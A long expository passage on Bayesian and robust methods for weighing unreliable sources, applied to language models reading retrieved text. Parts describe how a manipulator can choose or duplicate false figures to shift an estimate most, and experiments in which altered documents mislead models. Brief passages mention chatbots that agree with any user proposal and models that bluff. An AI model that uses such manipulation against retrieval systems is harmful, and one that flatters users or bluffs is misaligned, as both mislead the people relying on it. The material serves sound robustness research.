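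Some false claims are more common than their plausibility would suggest. Coyne designed dozens of dams, so a writer who doesn't know the answer may guess his name. If 30% of guessing sources would name him, the trust weight falls to 0.4 and the claim's probability rises only to 43%. A careful reader therefore needs to know which mistakes are common, which the number of possible answers doesn't show.

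Agreement between sources can make an odd claim more believable than an ordinary one. The chapter *Testimony* (2003) in *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose again that guesses follow plausibility and ε is 0.2. One source raises the probability of an ordinary claim from 50% to 90%, and that of an odd claim from 5% to 81%. A second, independent source raises the ordinary claim to 98.8% and the odd one to 99.7%, because two guessers would rarely hit on the same unlikely name. Independence matters a great deal here, because two pages that copied the same mistake would also agree on an unlikely name.

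The other extreme is a source that says yes to everything. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second favourable report from such a source can lower belief in a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and each of two signs appears 30% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. The source has an even chance of being a guesser, and guessers say "yes" 90% of the time. When the source confirms the first sign, the hypothesis's probability rises to 55%. When it confirms the second, that probability drops to 52%, because the chance that the source isn't guessing has fallen from 50% to 18% after the first report and to 6% after the second. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user proposes would be a source of this kind.

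### Discounting without a model of the noise

Glenn Shafer's 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, offers a way to avoid describing the noise. In Shafer's theory, a reasoner can assign belief to a set of answers without dividing it among the members. *Discounting* multiplies the belief that a source supports by 1 − α, where α is the discount rate, and assigns the remaining share, α, to the set of all possible answers without favouring any of them.

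*Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) gives an example of a sensor that divides its belief equally between "airplane" and "rocket". With a discount rate of 0.4, each keeps 0.3, and the other 0.4 goes to the set "airplane, helicopter or rocket". A Bayesian who used uniform noise would have to give a third of that 0.4 to each of the three, including the helicopter, which the sensor gave no reason to suspect.

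Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, explains the idea with the example of a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9. Betty says that a tree limb has fallen on his car. Her word justifies a belief of 0.9 that it has and a belief of zero that it hasn't. The remaining 0.1 isn't evidence that no limb fell, since Betty could be right even if she is unreliable.

The reasoner sets the discount rate before considering the claim, so Betty's word would justify the same 0.9 degree of belief if she had reported a meteorite. Under the Bayesian mixture, the meteorite report would sharply reduce the trust weight, unless Betty would also rarely report one when guessing. In Shafer's theory, an implausible claim can lower a source's reliability only when the reasoner combines it with other evidence. If a second friend, Sally, also has a 0.9 chance of being reliable and says that no limb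 fell, the two can't both be reliable. Ruling out that case and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives a belief of 9/19 for each story and 1/19 for neither friend being reliable, so Betty's reliability drops from 0.9 to about 0.47.

A prior can serve as the other evidence. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, Haenni and Hartmann (2005) consider a source whose behaviour is unknown when it is unreliable. If the discount rate is ε, they find that a claim with prior probability h has probability h/[h + (1 − h)ε] after the source makes it. Their formula for Bovens and Hartmann's witness gives the same value when a is 1. So a reasoner who assumes nothing about what an ignorant source would do is exactly as cautious as one who expects an ignorant source to have made this claim.

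For the Coyne claim, this gives 21% whichever list of engineers the reasoner uses, which is an advantage for text, where no list is satisfactory. However, a single source can multiply the odds on a claim by at most 1/ε, which is 5 here, even if it has volunteered a name that no guesser would have come up with. With 100 equally likely names, the Bayesian mixture would have multiplied the odds by 401.

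Mercier and colleagues extend Shafer's rule by letting the discount rate depend on the true answer. For example, a doctor may recognise some diseases well and others badly, so the same diagnosis can deserve more or less weight depending on the alternatives. This requires a separate rate for each possible answer, and someone has to estimate each one.

### Learning the noise probability

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate error rates without an answer key. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had graded the same patients' fitness for surgery, with no record of the correct grades. The method starts with a provisional grade for each patient, based on the doctors' votes. It uses these grades to estimate how often each doctor mistakes any given grade for any other, then uses those error rates to reweigh the votes and update the grades. The two steps repeat until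 the estimates barely change.

We can work out how often each source is noise from how often the sources agree, without looking up any answers. Suppose that three websites answer many yes-or-no questions, and that each either knows the answer or tosses a coin. Two sites always agree when both know, and agree half the time otherwise, so their rate of agreement is ½ + ½(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are their chances of tossing a coin. If sites A and B agree on 86% of questions, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 66%, the only noise probabilities that fit are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. This calculation assumes that the sites make their mistakes independently.

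MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, applies the idea to people paid to label text online, some of whom click through without reading. In the model, an annotator either knows the right label for an item and gives it, or spams, choosing a label by personal habit, such as always picking the first option. MACE estimates both how often each annotator spams (ε in the notation used for Bovens and Hartmann's witness) and which labels that annotator favours when spamming (a), so nobody has to assume that the noise is uniform.

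This works because annotators choose from a short, fixed list and many of them label the same items. Web pages meet neither condition. The claim about Coyne may appear on only one page, and the next claim on that page will have a different set of possible answers. A system could still pool all the claims from one website to estimate the site's noise probability.

The reasoner could also check some of those claims directly. Merdes and colleagues call this "outcome-based" estimation and give pregnancy tests as an example, since the outcome eventually becomes clear. The alternative is to judge a source by whether it agrees with what one already believes, which has its own problems. Suppose the reasoner's initial opinion of a site carries as much weight as ten past claims, of which one was noise, so ε is 0.1. The reasoner then checks five of the site's claims against a reliable register and finds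 two baseless. The new estimate of ε is (1 + 2)/(10 + 5), or 0.2.

If that site now puts the dam at 160 metres, the estimate moves by about 6 metres, down from 11 before the five checks, using the 10-metre prior and 5-metre error spread of the worked example. The reduction depends on how firmly the reasoner held its first opinion of the site. If that opinion had carried the weight of 100 claims, ten of them noise, the same five checks would have raised ε only to 0.11.

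The update treats every correct claim as informative, which is reasonable for names and dates but not for yes-or-no questions. Half of all guesses on those are right, so a site that gets 10% of them wrong is guessing on 20%.

The checks must also resemble the claims that the system will rely on, which is harder to arrange. Claims that are easy to check tend to concern well-known facts, and even a careless site usually gets those right. A site could pass a hundred such checks and still publish invented names for the designers of obscure dams. The measured ε would then be too low for obscure claims, where an accurate value matters most.

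Bovens and Hartmann's own model is much stricter, because it assumes that a witness either always knows the answer or always guesses. One proven error then shows that everything from that source is noise. Two different answers to the same question have the same effect, so the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for one man would make its answers on every subject count as noise. That is clearly too harsh for a language model or a large website, which may be reliable on one question and not on the next.

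The strict model is useful for deciding which source to ask next. When ε(1 − a) is more than one half, a matching second answer from the same source is better evidence than a matching answer from a new one, because it shows that the source probably isn't guessing. This holds only if a source that guesses does so afresh each time. An AI model may do that, but a web page will show the same wrong name at every visit.

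### Sources that admit ignorance

If a source says "I don't know" to a different question, that may also be evidence about whether the source is noise. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, argues that "people worth trusting admit to what they don't know", or more exactly, that a claim deserves more belief if its source has admitted ignorance about something else.

In Skipper's example, a reporter asks a foreign minister whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, and the minister replies that the government doesn't know enough to say. The reporter then asks whether a certain policy would work, and the minister says yes. The first reply makes the second a little more credible, because someone who bluffs or lies about everything would probably have bluffed the first time.

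Skipper proves that the rule holds under three conditions. The admission must make the source less likely to assert the claim if the claim is false, must not be evidence against the claim, and must not make the source less likely to assert the claim at all. The argument depends mostly on the first condition. The third can fail when the admission is alarming. For example, a friend who doesn't know the capital of Italy, but is sure about the capital of France, may just be confused.

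How much an admission of ignorance should lower the chance of noise depends on how common candour is. Suppose there are two kinds of model that each know the answers to 80% of questions. The candid kind admits half of its gaps, and the bluffing kind admits 2% of them. If the two are equally common, a claim from an unfamiliar model has a 16% chance of being noise, and a single "I don't know" on another question lowers this to 11%. If only one model in a hundred is candid, an admission lowers the chance from 20% to 18%, and the reasoner will see one on only about one question in 200. The argument is still valid but rarely applies, and the absence of an admission is almost no evidence, since nearly all models rarely admit their gaps.

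Bluffing has been common among real models, which fits the finding of Kalai and colleagues that most tests reward it. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% of the full set right, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right. But of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 46%. So the model that declined more often was a much better source, as Skipper's argument would predict, though more than half of its answers were still wrong.

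A model may also admit ignorance because it was trained to do so on particular subjects. Developers can teach a model to say that it has no access to today's weather, and it may do so every time while still inventing birthdays. Skipper describes a similar case in humans, an enthusiast for nineteenth-century technology who happily admits to not knowing the president of Switzerland but would be too embarrassed to say the same about the inventor of the light bulb. In both cases, the admission is weak evidence of how the source behaves on the subject that matters. Before lowering ε because a source said "I don't know", a system's builders would need to check that admissions on one subject correlate with accuracy on another.

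## Where the error model fails: biased, copied and strategic sources

The mixture model assumes that an informative source errs high as often as low, and that different sources' errors are independent. Much of the text that reaches a language model violates one or both assumptions. The examples here keep the earlier settings for the dam: a prior of 120 metres with a spread of 10, an error spread of 5 metres, a noise probability of 0.1 and a noise range of 1,000 metres.

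### A bias that every source shares

Suppose the dam stands 120 metres above the river bed, which is the height the user wants. A website measures every dam from the bottom of its foundations, so its figures are 20 metres too high. This is *systematic bias*, an error that pushes a source's reports in the same direction each time. The model gives the site's figure of 140 metres a trust weight of 0.985, up from an initial 0.9, and moves its estimate to 135.8 metres. Outlier rejection doesn't help, because the error is only twice the spread of the prior.

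More sites make the result worse, because averaging cancels the errors that differ from site to site but not the error they share. If 20 sites use the same convention and their figures centre on 140 metres, the posterior centres on 139.8 metres with a spread of 1.1. The true height is about 18 spreads away.

To repair this, the reasoner can add the common error to the model. Write each report as the true value θ, plus a bias b that all the sites share, plus an individual error of spread σ. The reasoner doesn't know b, but expects it to be around zero with a spread of β. The average of n reports, x̄, then misses the truth with variance β² + σ²/n, and (leaving the noise component aside) the posterior mean is

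m + (x̄ − m) · τ² / (τ² + β² + σ²/n)

As n grows, σ²/n approaches zero but β² stays the same. With β = 20 metres, one report of 140 metres moves the estimate by 3.8 metres, and a thousand such reports move it by 4. Without the shared bias, the thousand reports would move it by almost 20. The posterior spread also stops shrinking at about 8.9 metres, so the reasoner stays nearly as unsure as before.

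The repair makes the estimate more sensitive to outliers. The ordinary mixture completely rejects a lone page that puts the dam at 180 metres. With the repair, that page has a trust weight of 0.84 and moves the estimate by almost 10 metres, because a reasoner who thinks large biases are common has less reason to dismiss a distant figure as noise.

The reasoner also can't learn b by reading more reports, because θ and b appear only as a sum. A 120-metre dam with a bias of 20 and a 140-metre dam with no bias lead to the same predicted figures from every site. The reports provide evidence about the sum, but how the reasoner divides it between θ and b depends on the prior. If β is 20 metres, the reasoner attributes a fifth of the 20-metre gap to the dam's height and the rest to the bias. If β is 5 metres, it attributes four fifths to the height.

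Known answers let the reasoner estimate the site's bias, b. If it knows the true heights of ten other dams, and the site overstates them by 20 metres on average, then b is about 19.9 metres with a spread of 1.6. Subtracting b from the site's figure of 140 metres gives an estimate of about 120, close to the true height. A site with a consistent error is nearly as useful as an accurate one, provided that someone has measured the error and it is the same for dams nobody has checked.

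When no answers are known, the next best option is to compare groups of sources that have no reason to share a bias. Bernal and Peacock (2018) do this for astronomical measurements in *Conservative cosmology*. They group experiments that use the same telescope or the same analysis into one class, and give each class its own unknown shift. The typical size of these shifts is also unknown and has to be constrained by the data. On these assumptions, and with no prior knowledge of the quantity being measured, "a single experiment gives no information whatsoever". At least three classes are needed to give a proper probability distribution.

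When classes agree, allowing for shifts widens the result less as more classes are added. With N equally precise classes, the central part of the posterior has a width of σ/√(N − 1), compared with σ/√N for the conventional average. The difference is larger if the classes disagree. Bernal and Peacock combined five values for the expansion rate of the universe, ranging from 67.2 to 73.2 kilometres per second per megaparsec. The conventional average was 68.7 ± 0.6. Allowing for shifts gave 69.5, with an error of 1.7 upward and 1.4 downward.

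For a system that reads web pages, this means counting origins instead of pages. Twenty sites that took their heights from one national register belong to one class. The method still assumes that the shifts of different classes are independent and centre on zero. If every register measures from the foundations, for instance, the heights in every class are too large, the classes agree, and the reasoner is confidently wrong again.

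Statisticians normally check a model by comparing the data with its predictions. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes a reasoner who needs this check. Half the data come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, but the reasoner assumes that all of it comes from one curve or the other. As data accumulate, the reasoner swings between being nearly certain of −1 and nearly certain of +1, and spends hardly any time near the true average of zero. A plot of the data would reveal the mistake at once, but applying Bayes' rule doesn't require making one. A shared bias is harder to catch, because 20 figures scattered by 5 metres around 140 look just like what a model that assumes no bias would predict for a 140-metre dam.

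### Copies counted as witnesses

Several sources can also make the same mistake, called a *shared error*, because they copy one another or have a common origin. Suppose a writer invents a height for the dam and other pages repeat it. The next table shows how many metres the estimate moves if the reasoner treats the pages as independent.

| Figure on every page | One page | Two pages | Three pages |
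|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 11 | 35 | 37 |
| 170 m | 0.6 | 32 | 46 |
| 180 m | 0.01 | 1.0 | 48 |

One page that gives 170 metres barely changes the estimate. Two such pages move it to 152 metres, and three move it to 166, the same estimate the plain Gaussian model would give. If the second and third pages are copies of the first, they add no information, and the right estimate is still 120.6 metres.

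The mixture fails so suddenly because it assumes that noisy sources pick their figures independently. Agreement between pages therefore looks like strong evidence that they are informative, as it does when two guessers name the same unlikely engineer. The improbability of a 170-metre dam counts against this explanation only once, however many pages report that height. In the row for 170 metres, the second page multiplies the odds that the pages are informative by about 180, and the third by about 390.

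Heavy-tailed models behave the same way. In a case that O'Hagan and Pericchi describe, the posterior follows the prior when there are four agreeing observations, but follows the observations when there are five. Each observation makes the group's combined tail lighter, and the group dominates once that tail is lighter than the prior's. This is sensible for five separate measurements, but with copied text, one more copy of the same paragraph would change the reasoner's conclusion. Loh (2023) gives a related warning in *Robust statistics* that, when data are cleaned before analysis, several outliers can "mask" one another so that the cleaning step rejects none of them.

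The reasoner can assign a probability to copying. Suppose that pages give heights to the nearest metre and that the second page has only a 1% chance of being a copy of the first. If the first page gives 170, an independent second page would also give 170 about one time in 2,800, while a copy always would. A match therefore raises the probability of copying from 1% to 97%, and the two pages together move the estimate by 1.6 metres instead of 32.

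This works well for invented figures and less well for official ones. The calculation assumes that figures from honest sources differ by several metres, but if an engineer surveyed the dam and everybody quotes the survey, honest pages will match exactly too. A match is then little evidence either way, and the reasoner has to look at dates, links and shared wording. This may not matter much, since ten pages that quote one survey count as one survey anyway.

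### Bad reports that follow no known pattern

A uniform noise component is a guess about how bad sources behave. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber asked how much harm they could do if nobody assumed anything about them. In his model, a fraction 1 − ε of reports are the truth plus Gaussian error, and the rest may follow any distribution, including one an adversary has designed.

Such reports can ruin an ordinary average, but the median, which is the middle report in order of size, does much better. Loh derives its worst case, in which all the bad reports fall on the same side. Suppose there are 100 reports and the ten bad ones lie above all the good ones. The middle of the whole set is then around the 50th of the 90 good reports, or about their 56th percentile, where an uncontaminated median would sit at the 50th percentile. In general the bias b solves (1 − ε) · Φ(b/σ) = ½, where Φ(z)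 is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. This gives

b = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

The bias is 0.14σ if ε is 0.1, 0.32σ if ε is 0.2 and 0.97σ if ε is 0.4. For sources with an error spread of 5 metres, these biases are 0.7, 1.6 and 4.8 metres. Once half the reports are bad, the bias has no upper limit.

No other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias, as long as it meets the natural condition that adding a metre to every report adds a metre to the estimate. The proof uses two dams whose heights differ by 2b. An enemy can choose bad reports for each dam so that the good and bad reports together have the same distribution for both. Nobody can then tell from the reports which dam they describe, so any estimate must be wrong by at least b for one of the dams, however many reports there are.

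These biases are small compared with the 20-metre error that the foundation sites caused. Huber's model assumes that only a minority of sources are contaminated and that the rest err independently around the truth. A convention that all sites share violates these assumptions, and so does a false figure that appears on more than half the pages. The second case is a practical worry for retrieval because pages are so easy to write, and an attacker who can add them to the search results can choose ε, the fraction that is contaminated.

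Stronger assumptions about the bad reports give better guarantees. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) assumes that each bad report has the same Gaussian error as a good one but centres on some wrong value. The error in the estimate can then shrink to zero as reports accumulate. The trick with the two dams fails here because it needs bad reports with a precisely shaped distribution, and Gaussian error blurs that shape. According to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026), earlier work had shown that the estimate can converge on the true value when reports have Gaussian errors or Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, but left much open about other kinds of error.

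A robust estimator can either limit a distant report's influence or remove it. Huber's estimator limits it, so beyond a certain distance a report's influence stays constant. Tukey's gives very distant reports no weight. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) finds that when the contamination is lopsided, the median and Huber's estimator do not converge on the true value, while Tukey's does. But it concludes that valid inference with such methods seems to require detailed modelling of the contamination, which practitioners seldom do. The Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture is closer to Tukey's estimator. Both work best when the bad reports are far from the good ones, and an adversary has no reason to place them there.

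### Sources that know the rule

A source that knows the prior and the rule can publish 151 metres, the single figure that moves the estimate furthest (by almost 22 metres). If it controls two pages that look independent, it can move the estimate by 38 metres by publishing about 165 metres on both, because a more extreme figure is credible when two pages agree on it.

The reasoner could anticipate this by, for example, expecting half of all noise to come from manipulators whose figures cluster around 151 metres with a spread of 5 metres. A report of 151 then has a trust weight of only 0.15 and moves the estimate by less than 4 metres. But a manipulator who knows about the change can publish 140 instead and still move the estimate by 15 metres. Each time the reasoner adjusts the noise distribution, a different lie becomes the most effective, so the problem becomes a game between the two sides.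 The reasoner can reduce how far lies move the estimate, but it cannot reject every useful lie without also rejecting honest reports of the same values.

A source can also mislead without publishing anything false. Suppose a group that wants the dam to seem tall has ten honest measurements of it, each with an error spread of 5 metres, and releases only the highest. For a 120-metre dam, that figure will be 127.7 metres on average. The model gives a figure of 127.7 a trust weight of 0.996, and anyone who checks it will find a genuine measurement with proper records. If many groups do the same, the average of their figures will converge on 127.7 metres instead of the true height.

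The mixture's likelihood is wrong here because it describes a typical measurement, but the group published the largest of ten. A reader who knew that could correct for it by subtracting 7.7 metres. Readers usually don't know how many measurements a source left out, so the selection acts like an unknown bias. Selection is even harder to correct for in text, where a writer can choose among hundreds of true facts about a company or a war.

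Some sources slant their reports because they want to be trusted. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models a consumer who applies Bayes' rule but doesn't know how good a news source is. The consumer rates the source more highly when its reports match their prior beliefs. News firms that care about their reputation therefore have a reason to slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs. In the model, they do so even though it can leave everyone worse off, including the firms.

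The trust weights for the dam create this incentive. A surveyor who finds a height of 160 metres gets a trust weight of 0.35 for publishing that figure, but would get 0.985 for shading it to 140. The reader who most needed the correction would then receive a weakened version of it, with no sign that the figure was changed, and the mixture has no protection against this kind of flattery.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where consumers receive independent evidence about what happened. A surveyor who expects someone to remeasure the dam risks more by distorting the figure. This is a reason for an AI system to score sources against outcomes once they are known, as well as on how plausible the sources seemed when it read them.

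### Trusting whoever agrees

Suppose the system lowers a site's noise probability when the site's figures look plausible and raises it when they don't. This habit gives sources an incentive to flatter the system, but it can also mislead the system when no source is strategic. As in the earlier example of learning from checks, the system's initial opinion of a site counts as ten past claims, one of them noise, but here it checks the site's claims against its own prior instead of a register.

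Suppose the prior is 50 metres too low for each of ten dams, perhaps because the model's training text mixed them up with older structures. An accurate site gives the true heights, and the reasoner assigns each a probability of about 99% of being noise. After ten dams, the reasoner's estimate of the site's noise rate, ε, has risen from 0.1 to about 0.55. For a second site, which repeats the prior's errors, ε ends at about 0.05. The reasoner now trusts the second site more than the accurate one, so the next accurate figure will have even less effect.

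When many reasoners do this to one another, they can split into camps. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) simulates scientists who share evidence about a hypothesis but judge a colleague's reliability by how far the colleague's beliefs are from their own. A scientist who doesn't fully trust a result takes a weighted average of the beliefs they would hold if it were real and if it weren't. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) uses the same rule. With the settings of one illustration, a scientist gives the result a probability of 0.75 before hearing of it. The probability rises to 0.85 if the colleague who reports it has beliefs that differ by 0.3, doesn't change if they differ by 0.5, and falls to 0.6 if they differ by 0.8.

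Under the Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture, a distrusted report leaves the prior where it was, so it never moves a reasoner away from the claim. To move away, a reasoner must think that some sources are worse than random.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that does allow for such sources. Each agent assumes that another's yes-or-no opinion may have been reversed on the way, with a probability that depends on how much it distrusts the sender. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its own opinion and its distrust together. An agent trusts a sender more after they agree and less after they disagree. When a message is surprising, the agent mostly changes whichever it was less sure about, its opinion or its distrust.

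To test whether a language model behaves this way, Caticha and colleagues asked one how likely another speaker's judgment was to be sound, before and after the speaker strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion. In 86% of 712 such measurements, the model's estimate moved in the direction the rule predicts. They then simulated 100 agents that followed the rule. The agents started with random opinions and no built-in group loyalty, but they formed two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other camp. The rule is optimal for a single learner with a single noisy teacher, and the camps formed only when all the agents applied it to one another. The agents were simple linear classifiers, so it remains open whether 100 language models would divide in the same way.

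Results on a related model by the philosopher Erik Olsson have also been discouraging, and von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call some of them "disastrous" in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*. Their own simulations, which follow the agents over time, give somewhat more favorable results for agents that communicate and update their trust, though the researchers find this hard to interpret.

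Judging sources by how well they agree with what you already believe can still be rational. If a stranger tells you that the dam is 900 metres high, the implausible figure is a reason to doubt the stranger. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) formalises this in a theorem. It lists conditions that characterise ordinary Bayesian updating with full trust in a source, then drops the requirement that a report's effect depend only on how the probabilities of hearing it compare across the possible truths. Without that requirement, a report that was unlikely whatever the truth can carry less weight, as when an email from a colleague asking for money makes you suspect a scam. The remaining conditions imply a reasoner who is still Bayesian but gives some probability to a different account of where the report came from. If that account is pure noise, the reasoner underreacts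 to surprises, as with the Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture.

Noor and Yang also show that a form of confirmation bias follows. If a source is right 90% of the time, but a listener thinks there is a one in five chance that it is a coin toss, the listener treats it as right 82% of the time. If the listener already gives a claim a 90% probability, hearing "yes" raises this to 97.6%, and hearing "no" lowers it to 66%. If the claim really has a 90% chance of being true, the average of these two results, weighted by how often the source would give each answer, is 92%. The listener drifts toward what it already believed, whereas full trust would have kept the average at exactly 90%.

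The drift comes from the listener's mistake about the source. If the source really did answer by coin toss one time in five, the average would stay at 90% and the discounting would be correct. So the defence of judging sources by agreement holds for a reasoner whose prior and noise probability are both about right, but not for the one in the dam example, whose prior was 50 metres too low. A reasoner can't tell from agreement alone which of these cases it is in.

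Distrust of this kind also doesn't justify every form of confirmation bias. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence and became more convinced of their original views. In Noor and Yang's model, one report for a claim and an equally strong report against it cancel out for a listener who suspects plain noise, whatever the listener believed before. Explaining the experiment requires assuming that the two sides had different theories about how the evidence might mislead them.

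Checking against known outcomes avoids these problems. Where that is impossible, a prior with heavier tails at least allows a strongly contrary body of evidence to override it. This approach has limits in models with many unknowns. In *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression*, Gagnon (2023) finds that Student's t priors don't resolve every conflict that can arise in a regression, and proposes priors whose tails fall off even more slowly.

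### Other error models

The reasoner could keep the mixture but change its shape. For the foundation problem, the natural choice is an error distribution with two peaks, one at zero and one at +20 metres. If a fifth of informative sites measure from the foundations, one report of 140 metres moves the estimate to 127 metres, because the report could mean a 140-metre dam or a 120-metre dam with its foundations included.

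The estimate depends on how the model assigns the peaks. If each site chooses its convention separately, three reports of 140 move the estimate to about 137, since three sites would rarely all use the less common convention. If all the sites took their convention from one place, the estimate stays at about 127 however many sites there are. A skewed distribution, with a longer tail on one side, is useful when errors tend to go one way but vary in size. In both cases, the direction of the error has to be known beforehand, because it can't be inferred from the reports alone.

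A model can also give every report its own unknown error spread. Ting, D'Souza and Schaal built such a method for robot sensors in *Automatic Outlier Detection*. Each reading gets a weight that starts near 1 and shrinks as the reading departs from the fitted line. With their recommended settings, this amounts to assuming Student's t errors with two degrees of freedom. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated points, a fifth of them outliers that all lay above the line. With the outliers three standard deviations away, its prediction error was 0.027, against 0.133 for a Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture and 0.189 for a standard method that ignores distant points. With the outliers only one standard deviation away, the errors were 0.021, 0.029 and 0.088, in the same order.

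Ting and colleagues think the mixture may work poorly when no wide gap separates the outliers from the good data. That fits the dam example, where a figure of 151 metres does more harm than one of 500. But their result is for a thousand readings, a clear majority of them good, and a language model usually has only a handful of pages.

The simplest repair is *tempering*, which means raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. This flattens the likelihood, so each report counts for less. For Gaussian errors, a power of ¼ has the same effect as doubling the error spread. A power of 1/n makes n exact copies of one text count as one, as they should. Tempering does much less for bias, because the flatter likelihood still peaks at the wrong value.

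Bernal and Peacock compared their shifts with a method that estimates a power for each experiment from the data. Experimenters usually make sure that the scatter in their own data matches their stated errors, so the method corrects little. When experiments conflict, it can also produce a posterior with a separate peak at each reported value. Bernal and Peacock call it "dangerously optimistic" to assume that one of several flawed experiments is perfect. Their objection is reasonable for measuring instruments, since all of them may be slightly off and the truth may lie in between. But separate peaks can be right for the dam, where a page may simply be wrong, as with the earlier claim of 160 metres.

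The last table compares estimates, in metres, from three of the models on three sets of pages. In the second row, all the pages form one group with a possible shared bias of β = 20 metres. In the third row, the power is one over the number of pages.

| Model | Twenty pages at 140 m | Three pages at 170 m | One page at 180 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, pages independent | 140 | 166 | 120 |
| Mixture with shared bias | 124 | 130 | 130 |
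| Tempered mixture | 136 | 121 | 120 |

If the dam is 120 metres high, the shared-bias model does best on the first set of pages and tempering does best on the second. But if the dam is 170 metres high and the three pages that give 170 report separate surveys, the plain mixture is within 4 metres and the two repairs give estimates 40 and 49 metres too low. The figures on the pages are the same in both cases, so the choice of model has to depend on where the figures came from.

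## Experiments in which one model meets one false claim

If a language model weighed claims according to the mixture, a claim would have less influence the further it was from the model's own answer and the more confident the model was in that answer. The same claim would have more influence if it came from a reliable source, and none if the source was known to be guessing.

Researchers have tested these predictions by comparing a model's answers before and after it sees a claim.

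### Distant claims

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, replacing numbers with values from a tenth to ten times the true one, and names with versions that ranged from nearly right to absurd. "Bob Green", for example, might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

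The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, were easy to mislead. When GPT-4o could answer correctly without the document, it gave the document's wrong answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time, and the other four models did so between 40% and 63% of the time. But the models adopted the altered value less often the further it was from their own answer.

That decline counts against the plain Gaussian model. A document that states a dose without qualification appears to have a very small error, so a Gaussian reasoner would adopt its figure almost exactly, however far it was from the reasoner's own estimate. The decline is weaker evidence for the mixture in particular. The mixture predicts that, on a single question, a model will accept claims up to some distance from its own estimate and then quite suddenly stop. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to averages over many questions,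 and averaging turns sudden drops at different distances into a gentle slope. Other heavy-tailed models of the source's errors would also produce a slope.

The models rarely gave an answer between their own and the document's. In the cases where GPT-4o had been right, its answer matched neither its original one nor the document's only 6.5% of the time. A reasoner with a two-peaked posterior would behave this way if it had to give one answer and picked a peak.

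Numerical distance doesn't explain every result, though. GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation, while the reference work gives 30. It stayed at 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300, but switched to 45 when the document gave 45, even though 12 is much closer to 20. The model may have had enough information about the drug to rate 12 as an unlikely maximum, which a bell curve centred on 20 would not capture.

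*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a cleaner example. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A quick check of the last digit exposes the error if a calculator tool reports 138 but not if it reports 137, although the two figures are almost equally far off.

In more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis measured the probability a model assigned to each wrong answer before anyone proposed it. More probable answers were more persuasive. A tool whose mistakes resemble the model's own therefore does more damage than one that makes random mistakes equally often. This is why outlier rejection works poorly when the source and the reader find the same things plausible.

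### Confidence in the first answer

The mixture rejects a claim sooner when the prior is narrow. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its first answer. More confident models adopted fewer altered documents, but going from no confidence to complete confidence cut the adoption rate by only 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the subject. A completely confident Bayesian would never adopt a contrary claim. Part of this gap may be due to the measure of confidence, because these probabilities are too high. GPT-4o's averaged 0.68, but it got only 47% of the questions right without a document.

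Kawada and Kellis measured how much of its prior a model keeps. They compared the models with a Bayesian who uses the mixture for words, with evenly spread errors as a special case. This Bayesian multiplies the initial odds between two answers by a factor for the evidence. The models behaved as if they first raised the initial odds to a power. For the Bayesian that power is 1, but for the models it was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic questions.

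Suppose a model starts with odds of 100 to 1 for its own answer over the one a tool then reports, and the report favours the tool's answer by a factor of 20. A Bayesian would still favour the original answer by 5 to 1. If the model instead raises its initial odds to the power of 0.4, they shrink to 6.3 to 1, and it favours the tool's answer by about 3 to 1. Even at a power of 0.65, the top of the measured range, the two answers are about equally likely.

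A model whose probabilities are overconfident would have some reason to shrink them. But Kawada and Kellis read the initial and final odds on the same scale, so this justifies the shrinking only if the models' final probabilities are better calibrated than their first ones. The power also depended on the source, and models kept more of their prior when a user stated a value than when a tool returned it. A Bayesian would use trust in the source to adjust the factor for the evidence, not the weight of the prior.

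A model can also look certain and still be easy to shift. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Illusions of Confidence?*) picked 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the input, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read that other models preferred Jacob Palis.

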